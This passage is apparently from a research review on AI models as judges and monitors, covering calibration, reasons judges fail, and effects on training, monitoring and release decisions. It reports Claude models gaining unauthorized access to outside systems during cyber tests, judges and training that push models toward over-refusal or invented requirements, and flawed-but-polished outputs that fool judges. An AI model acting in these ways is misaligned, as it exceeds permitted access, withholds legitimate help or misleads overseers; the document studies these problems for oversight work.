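A wrong block also doesn't show how the chat model itself would judge, even if the classifier is a further-trained version of that model, as Sharma and colleagues' prototypes were. Cunningham and colleagues' probe comes closer still, because it reads the chat model's internal activity. But its score shows what a trained formula can extract from that activity, which may differ from the verdict the chat model would give if asked.

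## How well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

Setting a classifier's threshold by weighing the harm of missed detections against the harm of false alarms works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 messages a 2% chance of being harmful, and the developer allows messages at that level. If 200 are harmful, the developer has let through ten times the 20 it expected. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

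### Measuring calibration

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into groups by confidence. It takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, ignores the sign, and weights each group by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence in a verdict and z is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. Stating 50% confidence every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

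Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives 40 verdicts with 65% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. The table compares this judge with two others that give the same verdicts but state different confidence. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

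| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 65% | 0.11 | 0.207 | 0.62 |
| 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 72% every time | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

The first two judges rank their verdicts equally well, so they have the same AUROC even though the first is overconfident. The third has a perfect ECE because its constant 72% confidence equals its overall accuracy, but that confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this problem and reports AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score penalizes both faults, but doesn't show which one a judge has.

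### Good ranking with poor probabilities

Some of the strongest current models resemble the first judge. BGPT's *Can AI read science honestly?* (2026) tested five models in November 2026 on telling sound scientific studies from flawed ones. Brier skill is the improvement over always stating the base rate. The two zeros stand for scores at or below zero.

| Model | Flaw detection | AUROC | Brier skill |
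|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra Pro | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Qwen4 Max | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Command A+ | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPT-6.2 Astra Pro was the best at detecting flaws, but its probabilities were no more useful than stating 50% for every study. Half of the studies were flawed, yet most of the models gave probabilities of around 70% or higher. They leaned towards acceptance, like the judges that marked too many answers correct in Lin and colleagues' study.

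The ranking of the models is much less certain than the general pattern. The two right-hand columns come from only 74 items, so the differences in AUROC among the top four could easily be due to chance. BGPT also ran its own test and left out 12 of Claude Opus 5.5's answers because its program couldn't read them.

### Calibration of moderation classifiers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine moderation classifiers on 12 public datasets. They measured confidence as the probability each classifier gave to its label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts, which only six of the classifiers could label, and from 11% to 28% on replies, which all nine could label. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Several classifiers gave most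 of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts disguised to get past safety training, but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are correct, most of that error must come from right verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. The F1 score means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to the ECE.

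Calibration also depended on which chat model wrote the reply. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9% on replies by Qwen and 37% on replies by Koala. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier calibrated on one chatbot's replies will be calibrated on another's.

Some classifiers' confidence doesn't match their accuracy partly because they respond to the prompt when they should be judging the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank replies an average 63% chance of being safe after harmless prompts, but only 16% after harmful ones.

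The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which makes every probability less extreme. The developer divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T, chosen using labelled examples. With T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. The verdicts don't change, because the same label is still more likely. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine classifiers, but raised it for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. None of the three methods Liu and colleagues tried, including temperature scaling, brought any classifier's average below 10%.

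Some newer classifiers are better calibrated. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a classifier that outputs only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. A classifier that reasoned before giving its label had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so its threshold could hardly be adjusted. With false rejections limited to 1%, it caught about a tenth as much harmful content as usual. Strong classification doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, which had an average ECE of 8.75%.

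### Overconfidence in general-purpose judges

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges on 350 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was correct and the other was subtly wrong. The judge chose the better response and stated its confidence. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals the judge's average confidence if all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

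| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o seem to have been about equally confident, although one was right far more often, so these judges' stated confidence is a poor guide to which of them to trust. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

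The figures for the weakest judges are harder to interpret. Guessing between two responses should be right half the time, so Mistral Nemo's 20% accuracy suggests that the scoring counted ties or unreadable replies as errors. That would overstate how often it chose the wrong response.

### Confidence in their own answers and in others' work

Evidence is scarce and conflicting on whether models are better calibrated about their own answers than about other people's work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models the same answer as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the confidence measure. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also 10 to 26 points higher.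 GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with an ECE 8 to 11 points higher.

However, the models hadn't written these answers. The researchers inserted all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of apparent authorship. It still suggests that presenting a model's answer as someone else's is an easy precaution to take before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right.

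A comparison of two benchmarks suggests the opposite. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103, which is 28% better than stating 82.7% every time. In an earlier round of BGPT's test, the same model scored 0.216 when judging studies, only 14% better than always stating 50%. But the tasks have so little in common that the difference may have nothing to do with whether the model was assessing its own work or someone else's.

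Models can also be very overconfident about what they will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates implied about 54 successes, but it had nine. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were still useful for deciding which problems to try first.

### Letting a judge abstain

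If a judge's more confident verdicts are more often correct, a developer can keep the most confident ones and send the rest to people. But a cutoff on stated confidence is sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, and the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% cutoff.

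Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the confidence cutoff so that the judge's agreement with people stays above a chosen level. The judge decides which of two replies is better, and people label about 500 of the pairs. The procedure starts with a very high cutoff, takes the pairs where the judge's confidence is above it, and counts how often the judge and people disagree. From that count, it calculates the highest plausible disagreement rate. It lowers the cutoff step by step and stops before that rate exceeds what the developer will accept.

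For example, suppose the developer accepts 10% disagreement and 100 labelled pairs are above the cutoff. With 5 disagreements, the upper limit is about 9%, so the cutoff passes. With 8, the limit is about 13%, so it fails even though the observed rate is below 10%. The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ cutoff) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted disagreement rate. The guarantee can fail if the labelled pairs happen to be unrepresentative, but Jung and colleagues set the chance of this to at most 10%.

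A better measure of confidence lets the judge keep more verdicts. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error to 9.5%, from 21.5% when it stated its confidence directly. They also saved money by starting with a small model and passing a pair to a stronger one only when the small model wasn't confident enough.

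The table shows results on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, over 1,000 random choices of labelled pairs.

| Method | Pairs judged | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of 85% or more | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cutoff from the observed rate alone | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models in sequence, cutoffs from the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

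The method leaves more than a third of the pairs for people, and these are the harder ones. In a related test, human annotators agreed with each other less on the pairs the judge declined (82%) than on those it judged (90%). The guarantee covers only average agreement with people across accepted verdicts, so it doesn't rule out much worse performance on one topic or mistakes that people and the judge share.

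The labelled pairs also have to resemble the ones the judge will see later. The guarantee still held when the replies came from models missing from the labelled set, but a larger change could break it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the approach by giving uncertain items a second kind of evaluation before abstaining. The error rate stayed at or below its target in every setup tested.

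Passing doubtful items to another judge helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 92 errors on a health benchmark. Three other judges repeated the error in 56% of their verdicts on those items, about twice the 28% expected if they had erred independently.

### Correcting an average score

A developer who only needs to know how often a chatbot's replies are good can correct for a judge's errors without any confidence scores. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. If a share x of the replies is good, the observed pass rate is

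observed rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of good replies (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7), an observed pass rate of 60% means that the true share of good replies is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Of 100 replies, 50 are good and 45 of those pass, along with 15 of the 50 bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected score from such a judge is too high when fewer than 75% of the replies are good and too low when more are.

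Estimating sensitivity and specificity takes human-labelled examples. For this judge and an observed rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 200 to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points. With that many labels, the developer could estimate the true rate from the labels alone. Adding the judge improves precision only if it is accurate enough. Under their formula, a judge that recognizes good and bad replies equally well must be at least about 85% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a set of chatbot comparisons, although one was on an easier set.

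The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is near chance, because its denominator, Youden's J, approaches zero. If the observed rate is off by three points, the corrected rate is off by five points when J is 0.6 and by 30 points when J is 0.1. The formula also can't recover defects the judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of an AI agent's work in which people confirmed 23 defects and the judge found none, so the corrected defect rate was still zero.

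The correction still works when the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But those rates can differ between the models being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the confidence interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a corrected comparison.

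Even when the correction works, it fixes only the average. In the example with 100 replies, the developer learns that 15 of the 60 passes are wrong, but not which ones.

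## Experiments on why judging fails where acting succeeds

A model that answers a question correctly usually knows enough to judge an answer to it, so a wrong verdict needs an explanation other than lack of knowledge. Researchers have tested four explanations. When judging, the model may skip work that it does when acting. It may follow its own beliefs instead of the prompt. Acting and judging may depend on different internal signals. Training may also have developed only one of the two skills.

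### Judges that skip the work

When a judge fails on a trivia test, it is hard to tell whether it doesn't know the answer or doesn't look for it. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) avoids this problem by supplying a passage with all the necessary information. Two models answered questions about the passages and then judged their own answers. The questions came from four public datasets: SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage; DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic; and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

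The models answered more accurately than they judged on every set except MuSiQue. If the judging scores are plain accuracy, the models would have judged better on those three sets by accepting all their own answers, because their judging scores would then have equaled their answering scores. MuSiQue may be an exception only because its questions are hard, since guessed verdicts can score higher than answers when few answers are correct.

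To look for a cause, Bandyopadhyay measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and gave the proposed answer hardly any. This is consistent with the models not checking the answer against the passage when they judge.

Attention is weak evidence, though. A model can attend little to a sentence and still depend on it, or attend heavily to words that don't affect its output. A more direct test would be to change the relevant sentence and check whether the verdict changes. Two models are also too few to show that the pattern is general. The judges were given only their own answers, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of self-evaluation, suggested that a model's own answers may be unusually hard for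 it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between right and wrong.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested whether models judge better when given the correct answer. When asked to choose the better of two responses to a problem, the models chose wrongly on 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models chose correctly about 95% of the time. The models were also worse at solving problems while judging than when they only had to solve them, so a judge often lacked an answer it could have produced if asked only to solve the problem.

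Supplying the answer also makes judging easier, so the improvement doesn't prove that a missing answer caused every mistake. Some of the "solved" problems were probably lucky guesses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse response for 44.5% of the questions it had solved, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. But each question has four options, so a model would get about a quarter right by guessing.

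If a judge doesn't work out the answer, its verdict must depend on something else. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight older models as judges on mathematical problems and predicted 70% of their verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. The judges also tended to prefer the better model's answer even when that answer was wrong. However, the judges may not have used those features. Strong and weak models write differently, so the features could also help predict the verdicts of a judge that checked every calculation, since it would favor the stronger model most of the time.

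### Judges that stop at the right answer

Reasoning models often solve a problem before judging a solution to it, but this can mislead them when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues found that nine reasoning models missed many such flaws, and tested whether the right answer caused the mistakes. They took solutions that had fooled four open models and altered the models' internal activity so that the models processed the final answer as if it were one higher, while the reasoning steps stayed the same. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

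A careful judge would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the reversals alone show only that the models took the answer into account. In their written reasoning, however, the models criticized flaws in the steps much more often after the change, although the steps were no worse than before. The right answer seems to have led them to overlook or excuse flaws they were able to find. The evidence from their reasoning depends on another model's classifications, which matched human labels 74% of the time in a sample of 100.

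Some of the measured failures may be disagreements about how much a solution has to explain. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution asserted that he must have 20 trucks and cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which the study counts as a mistake. But the solution also mentions that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, so a lenient teacher might have done the same.

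Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from training that rewards right answers regardless of the reasoning, but they did not test this. They contrast the models with 195 people, who solved 81% of a set of easier problems and caught 75% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a drop of six points. Correcting for guessing shrinks the contrast. People accepted 83% of the sound solutions, so their corrected judging score is 0.58 and their reverse gap is 0.23. By the same calculation, GPT-5's reverse gap is at least 0.43, but Claude Fable 5's is at most 0.26. Since people show a gap too, a moderate one can arise without this kind of training.

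### Beliefs that override the prompt

Testers often give a judge a reference answer so that it only has to check whether other answers match. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark answers as correct if they matched the reference. For example, if the new reference named the racing driver Lando Norris, an answer that named him counted as correct, even if the judge would have given a different answer.

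The table shows the accuracy of five judges on science questions after the replacement. With the original references, all five scored above 91%. Half of the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 85.2% | 95.7% |
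| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the wrong reference. Judges followed references more reliably on fast-changing facts, about which they probably had weaker beliefs. Unrelated references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 49 points. Telling it more firmly to use the reference reduced this loss to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, possibly because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to bring in its own knowledge. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since Qwen3-30B's reasoning version did much better than its ordinary version.

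Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran a further test to confirm that belief was the cause. They took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference and made the judge's own answer the new reference. The judges were about as accurate with the new references as with the originals, which shows that they could follow a reference that agreed with their beliefs. But the originals contradicted those beliefs, so judges who always followed their beliefs over the reference should have done worse with the originals. Perhaps they held their beliefs only weakly on questions they had got wrong.

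A judge that ignores an absurd reference answer could be useful, since real answer keys contain mistakes, as Farrag found in programming benchmarks. Ignoring the reference counts as a failure here because the instructions told the judge to grade against it.

Safety judges behave similarly when the standard is a policy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety policy and then two altered versions. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. A judge that was always right under the original policy would therefore be wrong about at least 10% of the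 requests under the altered ones. Leaving the original policy out of the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges had been applying a standard learned in training.

The researchers then replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, but kept the definitions of the two classes. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. Under the original policy, they were about equally accurate with either set of labels. The judges could therefore apply the new policies better than their safety verdicts suggested, and the word "unsafe" seems to have made them revert to their usual standard.

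Alloula and colleagues also tried a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges followed it perfectly on requests about sports. But on requests unrelated to ball sports that were harmful by ordinary standards, the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya were wrong 15% to 45% of the time. Developers may want some of this rigidity, since otherwise a few words in a prompt could make a model label dangerous content "safe".

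Judges use the prompt when they have little prior knowledge. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. Prompts can also influence a judge too much. For example, instructions to explain and repair code made models reject more correct programs.

This rigidity can produce a reverse gap in a safety test. Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request but also considers any discussion of drugs unsafe. If the testers' policy allows factual discussion of drugs, the chatbot gets full marks for acting but loses marks for judging, even though it applied the same standard in both roles.

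### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could refuse a harmful request without recognizing the harm if the two depended on different internal signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that in open chat models, one pattern of internal activity corresponds to how harmful a request seems and another to whether the model refuses. Some requests that the model refuses register internally as harmless, and some disguised requests that it answers register as harmful.

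The researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal separately while the model processed harmless requests, to test whether the two have different effects. Strengthening either one could make the model refuse. When the researchers asked in the prompt whether the request could cause harm, strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal mostly left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal signal doesn't change the model's judgment.

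The second half of this test has a weakness. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers accepted that the refusal signal may mainly make the model produce words typical of refusals. "No" is such a word, but here it meant "harmless", so the signal may have favored "No" whatever the model's judgment was. The effect of the harmfulness signal is more convincing because it changed the answer. *HARC* (2026) also found separate signals, and its training method, which links them, made models safer without reducing their general abilities.

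*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had been retrained in different ways and complied with nearly all harmful requests. After one kind of retraining, the models still rated those requests as harmful and said an assistant should refuse them, about as strongly as the original models did. After another, they largely lost the ability to recognize harm. Retraining can therefore change what a model does while leaving its stated judgment intact. Since the ratings covered only harmful requests, they don't show whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

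Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to reflect on safety before answering, and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The version of Qwen that had kept its recognition of harm improved from 5.0 to 1.0, while the version that had lost it improved only from 4.8 to 4.1. They take this as a sign that reflection works by drawing on the model's remaining recognition of harm. Llama doesn't fit this explanation, because the version that had kept its recognition improved to 2.7 and the one that had lost it to 2.5.

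These experiments mostly explain how a model can recognize harm and still comply, which is a positive gap. They are relevant to the reverse gap only when a model refuses requests that it represents internally as harmless. If a test includes such requests that are in fact harmful, the model will refuse them but may judge them harmless.

Outside safety, a model may also have information about an answer's quality that doesn't reach its written verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that small models that write poor answers still contain strong signals of answer quality, which a trained probe can turn into accurate judgments. But Sun, Yeo and colleagues found no such signals for the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had wrongly accepted. A probe of the model's internal activity separated sound from flawed solutions with 89% accuracy where the model's own verdicts had been right, but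 it did worse than chance on the flawed solutions the model had accepted. Including such cases in the probe's training data barely helped.

### Training in one role or both

If models judge worse than they solve because developers train them mainly to solve problems, training them to judge should help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded some versions only for solving problems and others only for judging their own solutions correctly, and alternated between the two for the rest. Half the solutions in the judging exercises were wrong, so a model couldn't succeed by accepting them all.

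The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks and at judging another model's solutions to benchmark problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Solving, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
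| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training the models to judge made them about as good at solving as training them to solve did, and the largest model needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Training to solve barely improved judging in the two smaller models, but in the largest it raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve barely improves judging, but this may be less true of larger models, and they tested none above 7 billion parameters.

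*V1* (2026) found a similar benefit in programming. A model trained to write programs and compare pairs of them in the same training run wrote correct programs on the first attempt more often than one trained only to write them.

By contrast, training Bandyopadhyay's models to answer questions about passages made them accept too many answers as judges, and training them to judge made their answers worse. This may be because judging a mathematical solution uses much the same reasoning as solving the problem, whereas a model may learn to judge answers about a passage without practicing the skills it needs to answer questions itself.

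None of these three studies shows whether judging catches up with acting, but Sun, Yu and colleagues measured this more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before choosing between two responses, and gave half of the reward for a good solution and half for the right choice. This reduced the rate of wrong choices on problems the model could solve by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the choice. Judging still did not catch up with acting. The original rate was 37.3%, so even if the 16.2% reduction is in percentage points, the model chose wrongly on about 21% of the problems it could solve.

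### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The influence of prior beliefs has the strongest experimental support. Two studies, each with 13 judges, changed the reference or the policy, and many judges didn't follow the change. But prior beliefs explain wrong verdicts only when they conflict with the testers' standard. They can't explain why GPT-4 rejected its own trivia answers, since its beliefs would have led it to accept them.

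The second-best supported explanation is that judges skip or don't finish the work, and this probably accounts for more of the reverse gaps in question answering and mathematics. Giving judges the correct answer removed most of their errors in choosing between two responses, and making a right answer look wrong led them to notice flaws they had overlooked. The explanation is incomplete because graders of olympiad proofs still did worse than experts even with a reference solution.

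The third explanation is that judging and acting rely on separate internal signals. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can show cause and effect, but these experiments covered only a few open models, and most of the results concern models that judge better than they act.

The idea that training covers only one role has the least support. Training models to judge improves their verdicts, but it could do so even if a lack of such training didn't cause the poor judging. A better test would train otherwise identical large models with different amounts of practice in acting and judging, then measure both skills on the same problems.

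## What this means for oversight by model judges

Whatever causes a model judge's errors, the harm they do depends on how people use its verdicts. Those verdicts matter most when the judge supplies rewards in training, monitors deployed models, or scores the tests used to decide whether to release a model.

### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge is better than chance and its errors are random, the errors shrink the difference in reward between good and bad responses but don't reverse it, so they slow the learning without changing its direction.

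Errors that favor one kind of response are worse. Suppose a safety judge rejects 30% of the helpful answers to harmless questions about medicines, because of their subject, but passes every polite refusal. A helpful answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a refusal gets 1, so training teaches the model to refuse, even though the judge is right about most of the helpful answers. Developers can add a penalty for unhelpful replies, but it may not fully correct the problem. Ding and colleagues included one when they trained models on the models' own safety verdicts, and the models still refused more harmless requests than before.

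In programming, false rejections could teach a model to write needlessly defensive code. The judges Jin and Chen tested sometimes rejected correct programs for not meeting a requirement the judges had invented. For example, a judge might reject a function that averages a list because it doesn't handle empty lists, even though the task says the list is never empty. A model trained on such verdicts could get more reward by adding checks for empty lists everywhere. Jin and Chen didn't train a model on these verdicts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

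A judge that accepts flawed solutions can train a model to produce more of them. Suppose a model can approach hard problems in two ways. A plain attempt is right 40% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of right solutions and 10% of plainly wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.42. A polished argument with a gap is always wrong but passes 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.6. Training will favor the polished argument. Testing the judge before training might not reveal the problem, because the model rarely writes such arguments at that stage and the judge's balanced accuracy on plain attempts is 90%.

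Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar impression from working with current models, whose outputs seem to be getting more convincing faster than they are getting better, especially in work that is hard to check. Using a separate copy of the model as a reviewer helps but has systematic limitations. These observations from practice don't establish that errors in training rewards are the cause.

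### Monitoring in use

In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

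At this scale, even a low false rejection rate creates a lot of work. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search missed nothing. A search that misses 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an undiscovered incident.

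False alarms can also cause reviewers to miss real harm. Suppose 20 harmful events happen each day and reviewers can read 100 flags. One monitor catches 19 of the events but also raises 481 false alarms. Reviewers who read 100 of its 500 flags at random will find about four harmful events. A stricter monitor catches only 14 events but raises just 76 false alarms, so reviewers can read all 90 flags and find all 14 events. Sorting the flags by the monitor's confidence would help the first monitor if its correct flags tend to have higher confidence than its false alarms.

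### Decisions about release

Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if fewer than 1% of its replies in a test are harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would block every chatbot, including a perfect one. If the judge instead misses half of the harmful replies and makes no other mistakes, a chatbot with a true rate of 1.8% would measure 0.9% and be released. Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors fixes both problems, but only if the developer knows the judge's error rates on that chatbot's replies.

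In tests of dangerous abilities, false rejections can be more dangerous than false acceptances. If a judge is checking whether a model's answers about weapons are technically correct and it rejects correct ones, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

Judges are also part of developers' broader case that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support its assessment of misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developer didn't intend. Several concern the models themselves, such as whether they have strong hidden abilities and how likely it is that severe misalignment has gone unnoticed. Two concern whether safeguards would limit the harm from a misaligned model. An appendix on monitoring within Anthropic covers automated review after the event, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of code changes.

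In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

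The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. If most of the reassurance now comes from models' limited abilities, monitoring will have to provide more of it as models improve, and the monitors' error rates will matter more.

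### Testing a judge as a judge

A model's good behavior doesn't show that it can do any of these jobs. The evidence is strongest for refusals, since all 13 models in *SG-Bench* handled malicious requests more reliably than they judged finished replies.

How well a model solves problems is some evidence of how well it judges answers. Lin and colleagues found weak positive links between solving a question and judging an answer to it, and Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers judged problems of medium difficulty more accurately. A good solver is therefore a reasonable candidate for a judge. But a developer can't tell from its solving score how often it will reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and can learn this only by testing it on labelled examples.

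Those examples also have to resemble what the judge will see. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers assess newer models' answers. They trained three open models as judges, each in three ways, on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to choose the right one. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%, though all of them are now superseded.

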